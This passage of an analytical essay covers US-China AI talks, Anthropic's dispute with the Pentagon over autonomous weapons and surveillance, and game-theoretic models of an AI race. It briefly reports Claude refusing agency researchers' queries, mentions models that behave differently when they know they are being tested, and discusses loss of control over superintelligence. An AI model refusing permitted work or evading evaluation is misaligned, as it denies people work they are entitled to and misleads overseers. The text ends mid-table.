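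*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), an October 2026 article by 玉渊谭天, shows some of the overlap between experts and officials. 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, spoke to leading Track II participants and to someone involved in the Chinese side's negotiations. The article lists questions for the next official talks, such as what counts as a serious loss of control over an AI model and how quickly each country should report one. Unofficial participants may have helped put these questions on the agenda, though any official designing a warning system would have had to ask them.

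Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in talks on military AI, told KPBS that his Chinese counterparts had become more willing to talk even though they knew China was behind in some areas. This willingness may not extend to the people who equip the armed forces. In September 2026 China's defence minister, Dong Jun, called for rules on AI and warned that militaries might misuse it. Business Standard's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step up AI oversight* notes that at least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese armed forces had been trying to get advanced Nvidia chips.

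### The nuclear statement of November 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. About nine officials from each side met for seven hours and, according to Bloomberg, stressed that they both wanted to prevent a computer from starting a nuclear war. They reached no concrete agreement and did not schedule another meeting. The Chinese foreign ministry's list of participating agencies, published in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), includes commerce, technology and foreign policy bodies but neither country's defence ministry. At the meeting, the Chinese side also objected to American restrictions on its AI industry.

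On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to the White House statement in Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*. It was unclear at the time whether further talks would follow.

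Shanahan told KPBS that the nuclear statement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". He was well placed to know what the experts had discussed, but he was describing his own work and did not explain how the idea passed from the Chinese participants to Xi.

Sceptics can object that the statement required no concession from either leader, because neither was planning to let a machine decide on nuclear war. American documents support the objection. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment that summer in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

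The American policy of 2022 was broader than what Biden and Xi agreed because it covered the actions that inform a decision, whereas the joint statement covered only the decision itself. Under the joint statement, an AI system could assess radar warnings, conclude that an attack was under way and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. If that person had only a few minutes and no other information, they might have little control over the decision.

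China does not seem to have made an equivalent public commitment before 2024. In January 2022, it joined the other four recognised nuclear powers in promising to maintain and strengthen national measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. Their statement, which TASS published in full, does not mention AI. The Communist Party guards its control over the armed forces, so it already had little reason to let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first also gives it less need for an automatic response. However, the Pentagon believes that China is preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, which would leave its leaders much less time to decide.

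Between 2022 and 2024, China at least became willing to say publicly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the Woodside summit in November 2023, the press reported that Biden and Xi would make a pledge about AI and nuclear weapons, but they agreed only to hold talks on AI. In May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match the commitment to human control that the three Western nuclear powers had made, and Xi agreed that November. By then Chinese leaders had received requests from American officials as well as any advice from Track II, and without Chinese records nobody outside the government can separate the effects of the two.

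A weaker form of Shanahan's claim is plausible, namely that the experts made it easier for China to agree. Years of discussion could have shown Chinese officials that the Americans meant the commitment seriously and that it would not draw China into talks on reducing its arsenal, which Beijing has always refused. But if neither government wanted to automate the decision, the commitment did not take away an option that either valued.

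### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump and Xi took up AI again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that the delegations discussed how to keep criminals and other private groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent said that the United States had to keep its lead over China and that Beijing wanted to talk because of this lead. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers topics including Iran, aircraft sales and farm exports, but not AI.

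The governments did agree after the summit to hold new official talks. Some people in Washington valued them for competitive reasons. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, as saying that dialogue lets Americans see where China is going with AI and learn its vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials presumably see the same opportunity. If both sides treat the talks partly as a way to gather intelligence, each has a reason to reveal little.

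Chinese state media and commentators did not accept Bessent's explanation for the talks. They argued that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). A government that thinks its rival is seeking talks out of weakness may decide to wait for better terms.

The September talks began as trade negotiations, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said the two men would set up the AI dialogue within their trade talks and had already held its first session. Xi then visited the White House, and both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The next session of the dialogue was due by the end of November. The Americans called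 the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", while the Chinese continued to say "AI".

This arrangement put two officials responsible for economic policy, rather than weapons, in charge of the dialogue. The armed forces had a separate forum, and the presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. A working group of officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Chinese defence ministry's summary, published by Global Times (2026), refers to avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation but does not mention AI.

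### What the incident channel might do

Governments could use an incident channel if an AI system did something dangerous that looked like an attack. For example, an autonomous program built by an American company might break into a Chinese power company's network during a test, and Chinese officials might think the US government had ordered it. A quick, credible American warning could stop them from retaliating.

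The governments announced the channel without saying which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for sharing those reports. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Sharing such news would be the channel's most valuable use, but it would require each side to admit a fault in the systems it most wants to keep secret.

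In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was speaking to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which runs Track II talks and had chosen Beran as its next president. Experts there had an opportunity to influence him, but his attendance is weak evidence that they did. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

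It is also unclear whether the November session took place as a separate event. Some observers had expected it to coincide with the Shenzhen summit, and officials may have counted the presidents' conversation there as the session. The published American and Chinese accounts of the summit describe that conversation but no separate meeting on AI.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He called this an important achievement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump was less specific, telling reporters that the two countries had agreed on some "joint guardrails".

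The Chinese account is more general. Global Times (2026), drawing on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should improve communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them. Xi's words are compatible with what Bessent described, but they could also refer to civilian AI.

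Neither government appears to have published a text of the agreement. The two leaders and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint declaration in Shenzhen that same day, but Global Times' *Full text* (2026) shows that its four points covered United Nations reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, not AI. Russia's presence may have made AI harder to include, and Beijing may still confirm the agreement. Until it does, the only detailed evidence is a television interview with the US Treasury secretary.

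Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. The first part of his account covers "any" military decision, but the second covers only major actions. Later in the interview he said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. A commander could satisfy that version by approving an offensive and then letting thousands of drones choose their own targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not decided which operations are major or how much human participation is enough, or explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

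On the broad reading, the agreement would rule out most of what campaigners in Geneva wanted to ban. The narrow reading fits American policy much better, since it would be odd for the United States to concede in Shenzhen what it was protecting in Geneva that same week.

### The race outside the agreement

The CNBC interviewer asked Bessent how the United States could limit military AI with China while trying to win the technology race. Bessent replied that these were two very different matters, and that the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". He said that America was ahead in the race and "must stay ahead" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), and argued that American laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump said that whoever wins the race wins.

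The administration's actions that week fitted this view. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies from renting advanced AI chips in overseas data centres, which was a way around earlier limits on buying them. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Bessent's department had directed and written it with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

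A government can sensibly try to slow a rival's technology while agreeing with that rival to avoid accidents, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. But Chinese leaders could take the new restrictions as proof that American talk of shared risks is a way to hold China back. Beran told KPBS that this fear, along with the use of AI as a weapon in other disputes, makes AI one of the hardest subjects for the two countries to discuss.

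### Whether a limit on use slows development

Countries can obey limits on using a weapon and still develop it. Several parties to the Geneva Protocol did this with chemical and biological weapons. The 2024 and 2026 agreements likewise restrict only what AI may decide, so they don't prevent either country from building military AI.

In the payoff table, a state gets 4 from racing while its rival holds back. A rule on use has to lower that payoff by more than 1 before restraint becomes the better response. Automating the final decision to use nuclear weapons was worth almost nothing to either government, so giving it up leaves the payoff close to 4. Requiring a person to approve every drone strike would lower it much more, particularly where jamming cuts the radio link, but neither government has offered to accept that requirement.

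A rule that prevents accidents could make racing more attractive. Suppose a government puts *c*, the harm it expects from its own racing, at 1.2, including 0.4 for the danger that an automated system will start a war by mistake. It would then hold back if it were confident enough that its rival would too. If requiring human approval removes this danger without weakening its military, *c* falls to 0.8 and the government races whatever its rival does. If waiting for approval also slows its weapons enough to reduce its gain from racing by 0.3, the total loss is 1.1 and mutual restraint is still possible. These numbers are invented, but governments will most easily accept rules that take away little military advantage, and those rules do the least to slow the race.

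Such rules can still be worth having, because a race with a lower risk of accidental nuclear war is much better, even if both countries spend just as much on it. A rule can also discourage some development, because planners have little reason to pay for a system they expect never to be allowed to use. Rules are more likely to have this effect on automated nuclear launch, which few officers want, than on autonomous drones, which many want.

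Because human control is hard to verify, states also have an incentive to develop fully autonomous weapons. A government that suspects its rival of preparing to remove the approval step has a reason to keep fully autonomous versions of its own weapons ready. Both governments could then obey the rule in peacetime while developing the weapons it was meant to keep out of war.

Specialists who follow the official talks do not expect them to restrain the race soon. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. He suggested technical exchanges on, for example, how to test models that behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same event that arms control was not yet suitable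 for AI because the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data needed to negotiate. Both men's remarks appear in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, gave a reason more closely tied to incentives. In remarks that VOA reported, he said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought the modest results of the September summit might already be near the most the relationship could support.

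## American AI experts and the Pentagon, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, American AI experts have pushed their government in opposite directions on military AI. In April of that year, about 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter asking the company to stop helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. In August, Congress created a commission to advise on using AI for national security, which a former Google chief executive went on to chair. By late 2026, one leading AI company was fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while its rivals had signed contracts.

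### The protest over Project Maven

American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so in 2017 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up the Pentagon's Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in the footage. Its first director was Jack Shanahan, the general who later joined unofficial talks with China. When Google's part became public in March 2018, the company said its software only flagged images for people to review. Google employees answered that the military, once it had the technology, could easily use it for attacks.

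In June Google announced that it would not renew the Maven contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract. Management had wanted the Maven work and gave it up within about three months, so the protest clearly changed what Google did.

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software mainly to governments and large firms, took over as the main supplier, and Anduril, a weapons company, also won work. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines data from drones, satellites and other sources. By then American forces had used Maven's software to help find targets for air strikes in the Middle East, as the Google employees had feared.

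Google also returned to military work. In February 2025 it removed the ban on weapons from its AI principles, and that July the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each.

### Scarce talent and a shared culture

Belfield attributed the AI community's early successes to a coherent shared culture and high demand for scarce talent. He opened his 2020 paper with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, telling AI researchers that the best thing they could do was "vote with their feet". In 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post that explained Google's new principles and cited global competition for leadership in AI.

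Top researchers are still scarce. Belfield quoted salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for specialists with little experience, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few people packages worth more than $100 million. But scarcity no longer gives employees much influence over military work, because companies competing for a few leading researchers can still replace most of the staff who protest. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

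Belfield's analysis helps explain why the victory over Maven did not last. He thought Google was more exposed to public opinion than Palantir because Google depends on consumers and Palantir on large clients. The Pentagon could therefore move the work to a company that protests were less likely to hurt. He also described employees as veto players, but they can block a project only if employees at every capable company refuse to do it.

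Suppose four companies can do a job and each has a 50% chance of refusing it. If they decide independently, all four refuse only one time in 16. If they share a professional norm so strong that all refuse or none do, the Pentagon has no supplier half the time. Scarce talent gives workers power over one employer, but they need a shared culture to extend that power to a whole industry.

The evidence on culture is mixed. Belfield cited a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. He left open whether newcomers would adopt the same norms, since a larger community might be less cohesive but university ethics courses might make the next generation more engaged. He also warned that the network favouring an accommodation with the armed forces might be more cohesive. Some of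 the old culture still survived in March 2026, when employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to the docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They signed in a personal capacity, a smaller sacrifice than refusing to work, and their employers continued to do business with the Pentagon.

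### A commission to go faster

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had 15 members, most of them chosen by members of Congress. Eric Schmidt, who had run Google for ten years, was the chair, and Work, who had set up Maven, was his deputy. The other members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Google and Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, as well as researchers and former officials. Congress had asked them how to advance AI for national security and defence, which largely settled the direction of their advice before they met.

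In its *Final Report* (2021), the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence argued that AI would let armed forces find targets, decide and strike faster than people could respond unaided. It warned that a country defending itself without AI against a rival that used it would be inviting disaster. The commission thought that China had the talent and ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and that the leading country would influence whether the technology served free or authoritarian societies. It wanted the US armed forces to be ready to use AI throughout their work by 2025.

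The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It believed such weapons could comply with the laws of war if their makers designed and tested them properly and a human commander authorised their use. It also pointed out that states had not agreed on what a ban would cover and had no reliable way to verify one. It thought Russia and China would probably break any promise they made, which would put the countries that kept theirs at a disadvantage.

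In the terms used earlier, the commission put *p*, the chance that the rival will hold back, close to zero. A government that accepts this estimate will hold back only if it puts *c*, the harm from its own racing, above 2. But the commission did see some harm in racing, and warned that AI systems on opposing sides could interact in unexpected ways and escalate a crisis faster than leaders could control it. It therefore asked for much more testing, during development and after weapons entered service, and for talks with Russia and China about crises. It also recommended research into verifying future arms control agreements, which might eventually raise *p*.

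The commission's main advice was to speed up, but it also made one of the most successful calls for restraint in military AI. It wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The Biden administration made the commitment in 2022, and Xi Jinping agreed to a version of it in 2024.

The government followed the rest of the advice unevenly:

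| The commission's recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Give the Pentagon's AI centre a direct line to the department's leaders | Congress required this in the defence act for 2021 |
| Build a shared computing resource for AI researchers | The same act set up a task force, and a pilot began in 2024 |
| Subsidise chip factories, with a 40% tax credit | In 2022 Congress provided about $52 billion and a 25% tax credit |
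| Raise civilian spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 | Spending stayed far below this |
| Create a technology council in the White House under the vice president | No president created it |
| Found an academy to train digital specialists for government | Congress did not found it |

The commission's most expensive success, the funding for chip factories, had other causes. Congress had authorised subsidies before the commission's final report came out, and a worldwide chip shortage had made them popular. The commission probably helped with less visible changes, such as the one to the status of the Pentagon's AI centre. The government already feared falling behind, and the commission gave it a detailed list of actions, which is easier than changing what a government wants.

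Several members also worked for companies that sold cloud services to the government, and CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. McNamara's worry that money might compromise AI experts applies here, though these interests don't make the commission's arguments wrong. When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt set up a private organisation to continue its work. The Google protesters had no comparable institution to keep making their case to Congress.

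### Anthropic's two limits

The next refusal came from the management of Anthropic, which makes Claude, a large language model that American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon still granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it one of the $200 million agreements.

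In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The company also believed AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated.

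Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was narrower than the Geneva campaigners'. He accepted in a public statement on 26 February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence once the technology was good enough. But "all lawful uses" could already cover them, because American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and lets officials decide what is appropriate.

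Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The threats were inconsistent, since the second implied that the military needed a product the first would label a security risk.

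Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to find replacements, and issued the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote that "we are very close here", which suggests he still wanted Claude.

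### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures that month and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand. The law before her concerned sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. She also noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier.

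On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority decided that the law in that case, which covers risks from "any person", did not require hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the judges thought Anthropic had provoked the order by refusing a contract term, not by its public advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that this law requires malicious intent too.

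Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a military operation. Lin had found this evidence weak. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation.

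The appeals court judges also worried about unpredictability. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei had used a similar argument to explain why Claude should not control weapons. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, later cited Anthropic's own warnings about advanced AI in support of the Pentagon. Anthropic's evidence that AI was unreliable had become a reason to exclude the company. Yet the government had conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind, so any concern about unpredictability applied equally to Claude's replacements.

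Lin's ruling permanently blocks the first designation, while the second remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case.

Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk because its terms forbade "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. His description goes well beyond the two limits in the court record. He may have been describing the company's general terms, since Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had agreed to drop most restrictions for the Pentagon.

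### What the rivals accepted

Axios reported in February that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI says its contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

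The contract language that OpenAI published in February was weaker than Anthropic's limits, although the two sound similar. It allowed the model to be used for all lawful purposes, and barred it from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon can change its own policy, but Anthropic's limit would have applied regardless. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though as the head of a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

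The Pentagon could apparently accept written limits on autonomous weapons as long as it could decide what they meant. Anthropic's limit was no easier to enforce in practice than those. Lin found that the company could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor shut the model down, so it depended on the Pentagon to keep its word. The dispute was therefore mainly about who had the authority to decide.

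### Calls to slow AI and a command to speed it up

Some experts also wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI, rather than its use in weapons. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter appeared in July 2026, and Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, promised to match it, and Musk posted that Amodei was right.

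If AI companies slowed down, military AI would probably slow too, because the Pentagon buys many of its models from them. But Trump answered within days that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord was voluntary and did not commit anyone to slow down.

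The next day Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) reports that a four-star officer will lead it. The United States has only 11 such top-level commands, and created the last one, for space, in 2019. The Pentagon hopes to launch the command by October 2027 and needs Congress's approval, according to From the Trenches World Report's *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*. The Pentagon has also asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them, as part of a plan to triple spending on autonomous warfare, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026).

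Hegseth said that war was changing faster than the procurement process meant to support it, and pointed to the cheap, accurate weapons that new technology had made possible. The Schmidt commission had also complained about slow procurement in 2021. However, drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, and Hegseth could have reached his view from that evidence without the commission's influence.

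### Whether refusal changes more than the supplier

When a supplier refuses to work with a government, the government's benefit from racing falls by however much better that supplier was than the next best one, plus the trouble of switching. That loss was small in 2018 and larger in 2026. The American military continued to use Claude in its war with Iran after the talks with Anthropic had collapsed, and other agencies were soon discussing how to use Mythos, the company's new model for finding software weaknesses. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". The Pentagon accepted the trouble of switching anyway, and there is no public evidence that it cancelled, delayed or limited an autonomous weapon because of the dispute.

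If the refusal had slowed the United States, officials who think like Schmidt's commission would have seen the slowdown as unilateral restraint and looked harder for a new supplier.

Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of two uses, at least under its contracts, and made public an argument that officials would normally have settled in private. It may also have made it easier for OpenAI to ask for written limits. These effects concern the terms on which companies supply the Pentagon more than what the United States expects to gain from racing.

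Refusing the Pentagon may also become harder. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It could afford the loss because it raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might give in under little pressure.

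An act of Congress could bind the Pentagon whichever company it hired, so the experts would no longer need every company to refuse. The law would still restrain only the American side of the race. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI.

Because the experts are divided, officials can for now largely choose which advice to follow, as Truman could in 1949 when physicists were split. Hegseth could reject Amodei's judgement about reliability because other companies were willing to supply the Pentagon. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also supported Anthropic in court, but the Pentagon still did not change its position. When Hegseth announced the new command, he named Musk, Luckey and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, to lead a study of the future of war. Luckey's company sells autonomous weapons, and Musk had signed the 2015 open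 letter calling for a ban on them.

Officials have less choice when the two camps agree. Schmidt's commission and the campaigners for restraint both wanted humans to control nuclear launch, and no prominent group of American experts argued for letting a machine decide. The government committed to human control, though it gave up nothing it wanted. The experts have not yet agreed on a limit that would require the armed forces to give up something they want.

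## Whether calling the AI race costly or unreliable slows it

When Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, Pete Hegseth decided to find other suppliers. Other experts have warned that the winner of an AI race could lose control of its AI, or that a country close to winning would provoke an attack on its data centres. A government that expects its own weapons to fail has a reason to hold back even if its rival does not. If it fears a disaster that would strike everyone, it may gain little by holding back unless its rival does too.

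### Weapons that fail their owners

Paul Scharre, who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security, has long argued that rushed AI weapons may harm the forces that use them. In Foreign Affairs (2019), he wrote that falling behind was a smaller danger to each country than everyone rushing to deploy unsafe systems because they believed they were in a race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) explained how this could happen.

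Systems that learn from data are often brittle. They work well in familiar conditions but can fail suddenly in new ones. Battlefields are full of new conditions, and opponents try to cause failures. In 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, judged that deep neural networks were not yet reliable and doubted that engineers could validate them as they do other software. Two years later the RAND Corporation found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications would perform safely.

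The Pentagon has taken shortcuts with testing before. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to fly like a helicopter or a plane, it planned 103 tests of a condition in which a descending rotor loses lift. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme ran 33. In April 2000 an Osprey crashed because of this condition, killing 19 service members.

The Osprey also illustrates the main objection to Scharre's argument. Four crashes killed 30 people during its development, but the Pentagon continued the program because it wanted the aircraft. Scharre notes that armed forces treat accidents as a tragic but unavoidable part of their work. Accidents caused nearly 32% of American service members' deaths between 2006 and 2020. Officers used to such losses may believe the warnings about unreliable AI and still think AI weapons are worth having.

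Governments may also think that being without military AI is more dangerous. In a debate described in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, the team defending the strategy argued that technological inferiority was the greatest risk and that an imperfect strategy now was better than a perfect one later. In the basic payoff table, a government will hold back alone only if its own weapons' failures reduce its payoff by more than 2. A few crashes in training would hardly be enough. Experts would have to warn of something much worse, such as weapons that failed throughout a war or started one.

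Scharre wants more testing, but he doesn't ask the United States to stay out of the competition. He objects to the phrase "arms race" because it encourages shortcuts. Scholars usually reserve the term for rapid growth in military spending, often above 10% a year. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research in 2020 at $5 billion, about 0.7% of its budget, and Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI's share was still roughly 1%. He sees a contest over which armed forces can adopt the technology best. But countries can cut corners in that contest without spending much.

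### A disaster that the winner would share

Some experts instead have in mind superintelligence, an AI system that would be far better than people at almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, but in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. That is roughly AI as capable as a person, and it might soon lead to superintelligence.

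*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) answers the supporters of such a programme from their own assumptions, which are that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. To provide that advantage, the system would have to overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents and improve too fast for them to catch up. A rival that expected this would have good reason to attack before the system was ready.

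Fast improvement would also leave the system's makers very little time to learn to control it. If they failed, they would face a machine capable of defeating any army, including their own. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have the same power over their fellow citizens, which Katzke and Futerman think could end American democracy. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because foreign governments would either steal the research and erase the lead or, if they could not, have more reason to attack.

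Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma (also called an assurance game). In their example, each side gets 10 from mutual restraint and 1 from mutual racing, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is greater than one in nine. They therefore believe that even very imperfect verification could work. Their conclusion depends heavily on the gap between 10 and 2, and those numbers are illustrative.

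A sceptical government can reject the assumption that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Others expect spying to erase any lead. A government that agreed with them would see less reason to race to superintelligence, but also less reason to fear the race. Fearon's doubts would give it no reason to slow its work on drones or targeting software.

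Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because AI's civilian and military uses are nearly impossible to tell apart and both will spread through society. They want to limit only superintelligence projects, which would need huge data centres visible by satellite. Their argument could therefore succeed completely without slowing most military AI racing.

### How a shared loss changes the payoffs

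A government may accept that superintelligence could destroy it and still build it. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that puts the chance of losing control of its own system at 10%. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It builds the system because 10% is less than 20%.

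The payoff table shows why warnings of a shared disaster have this weakness. Suppose that if either side races, both face the same expected loss, *D*.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −*D*, 4 − *D* |
| A races | 4 − *D*, −*D* | 2 − *D*, 2 − *D* |

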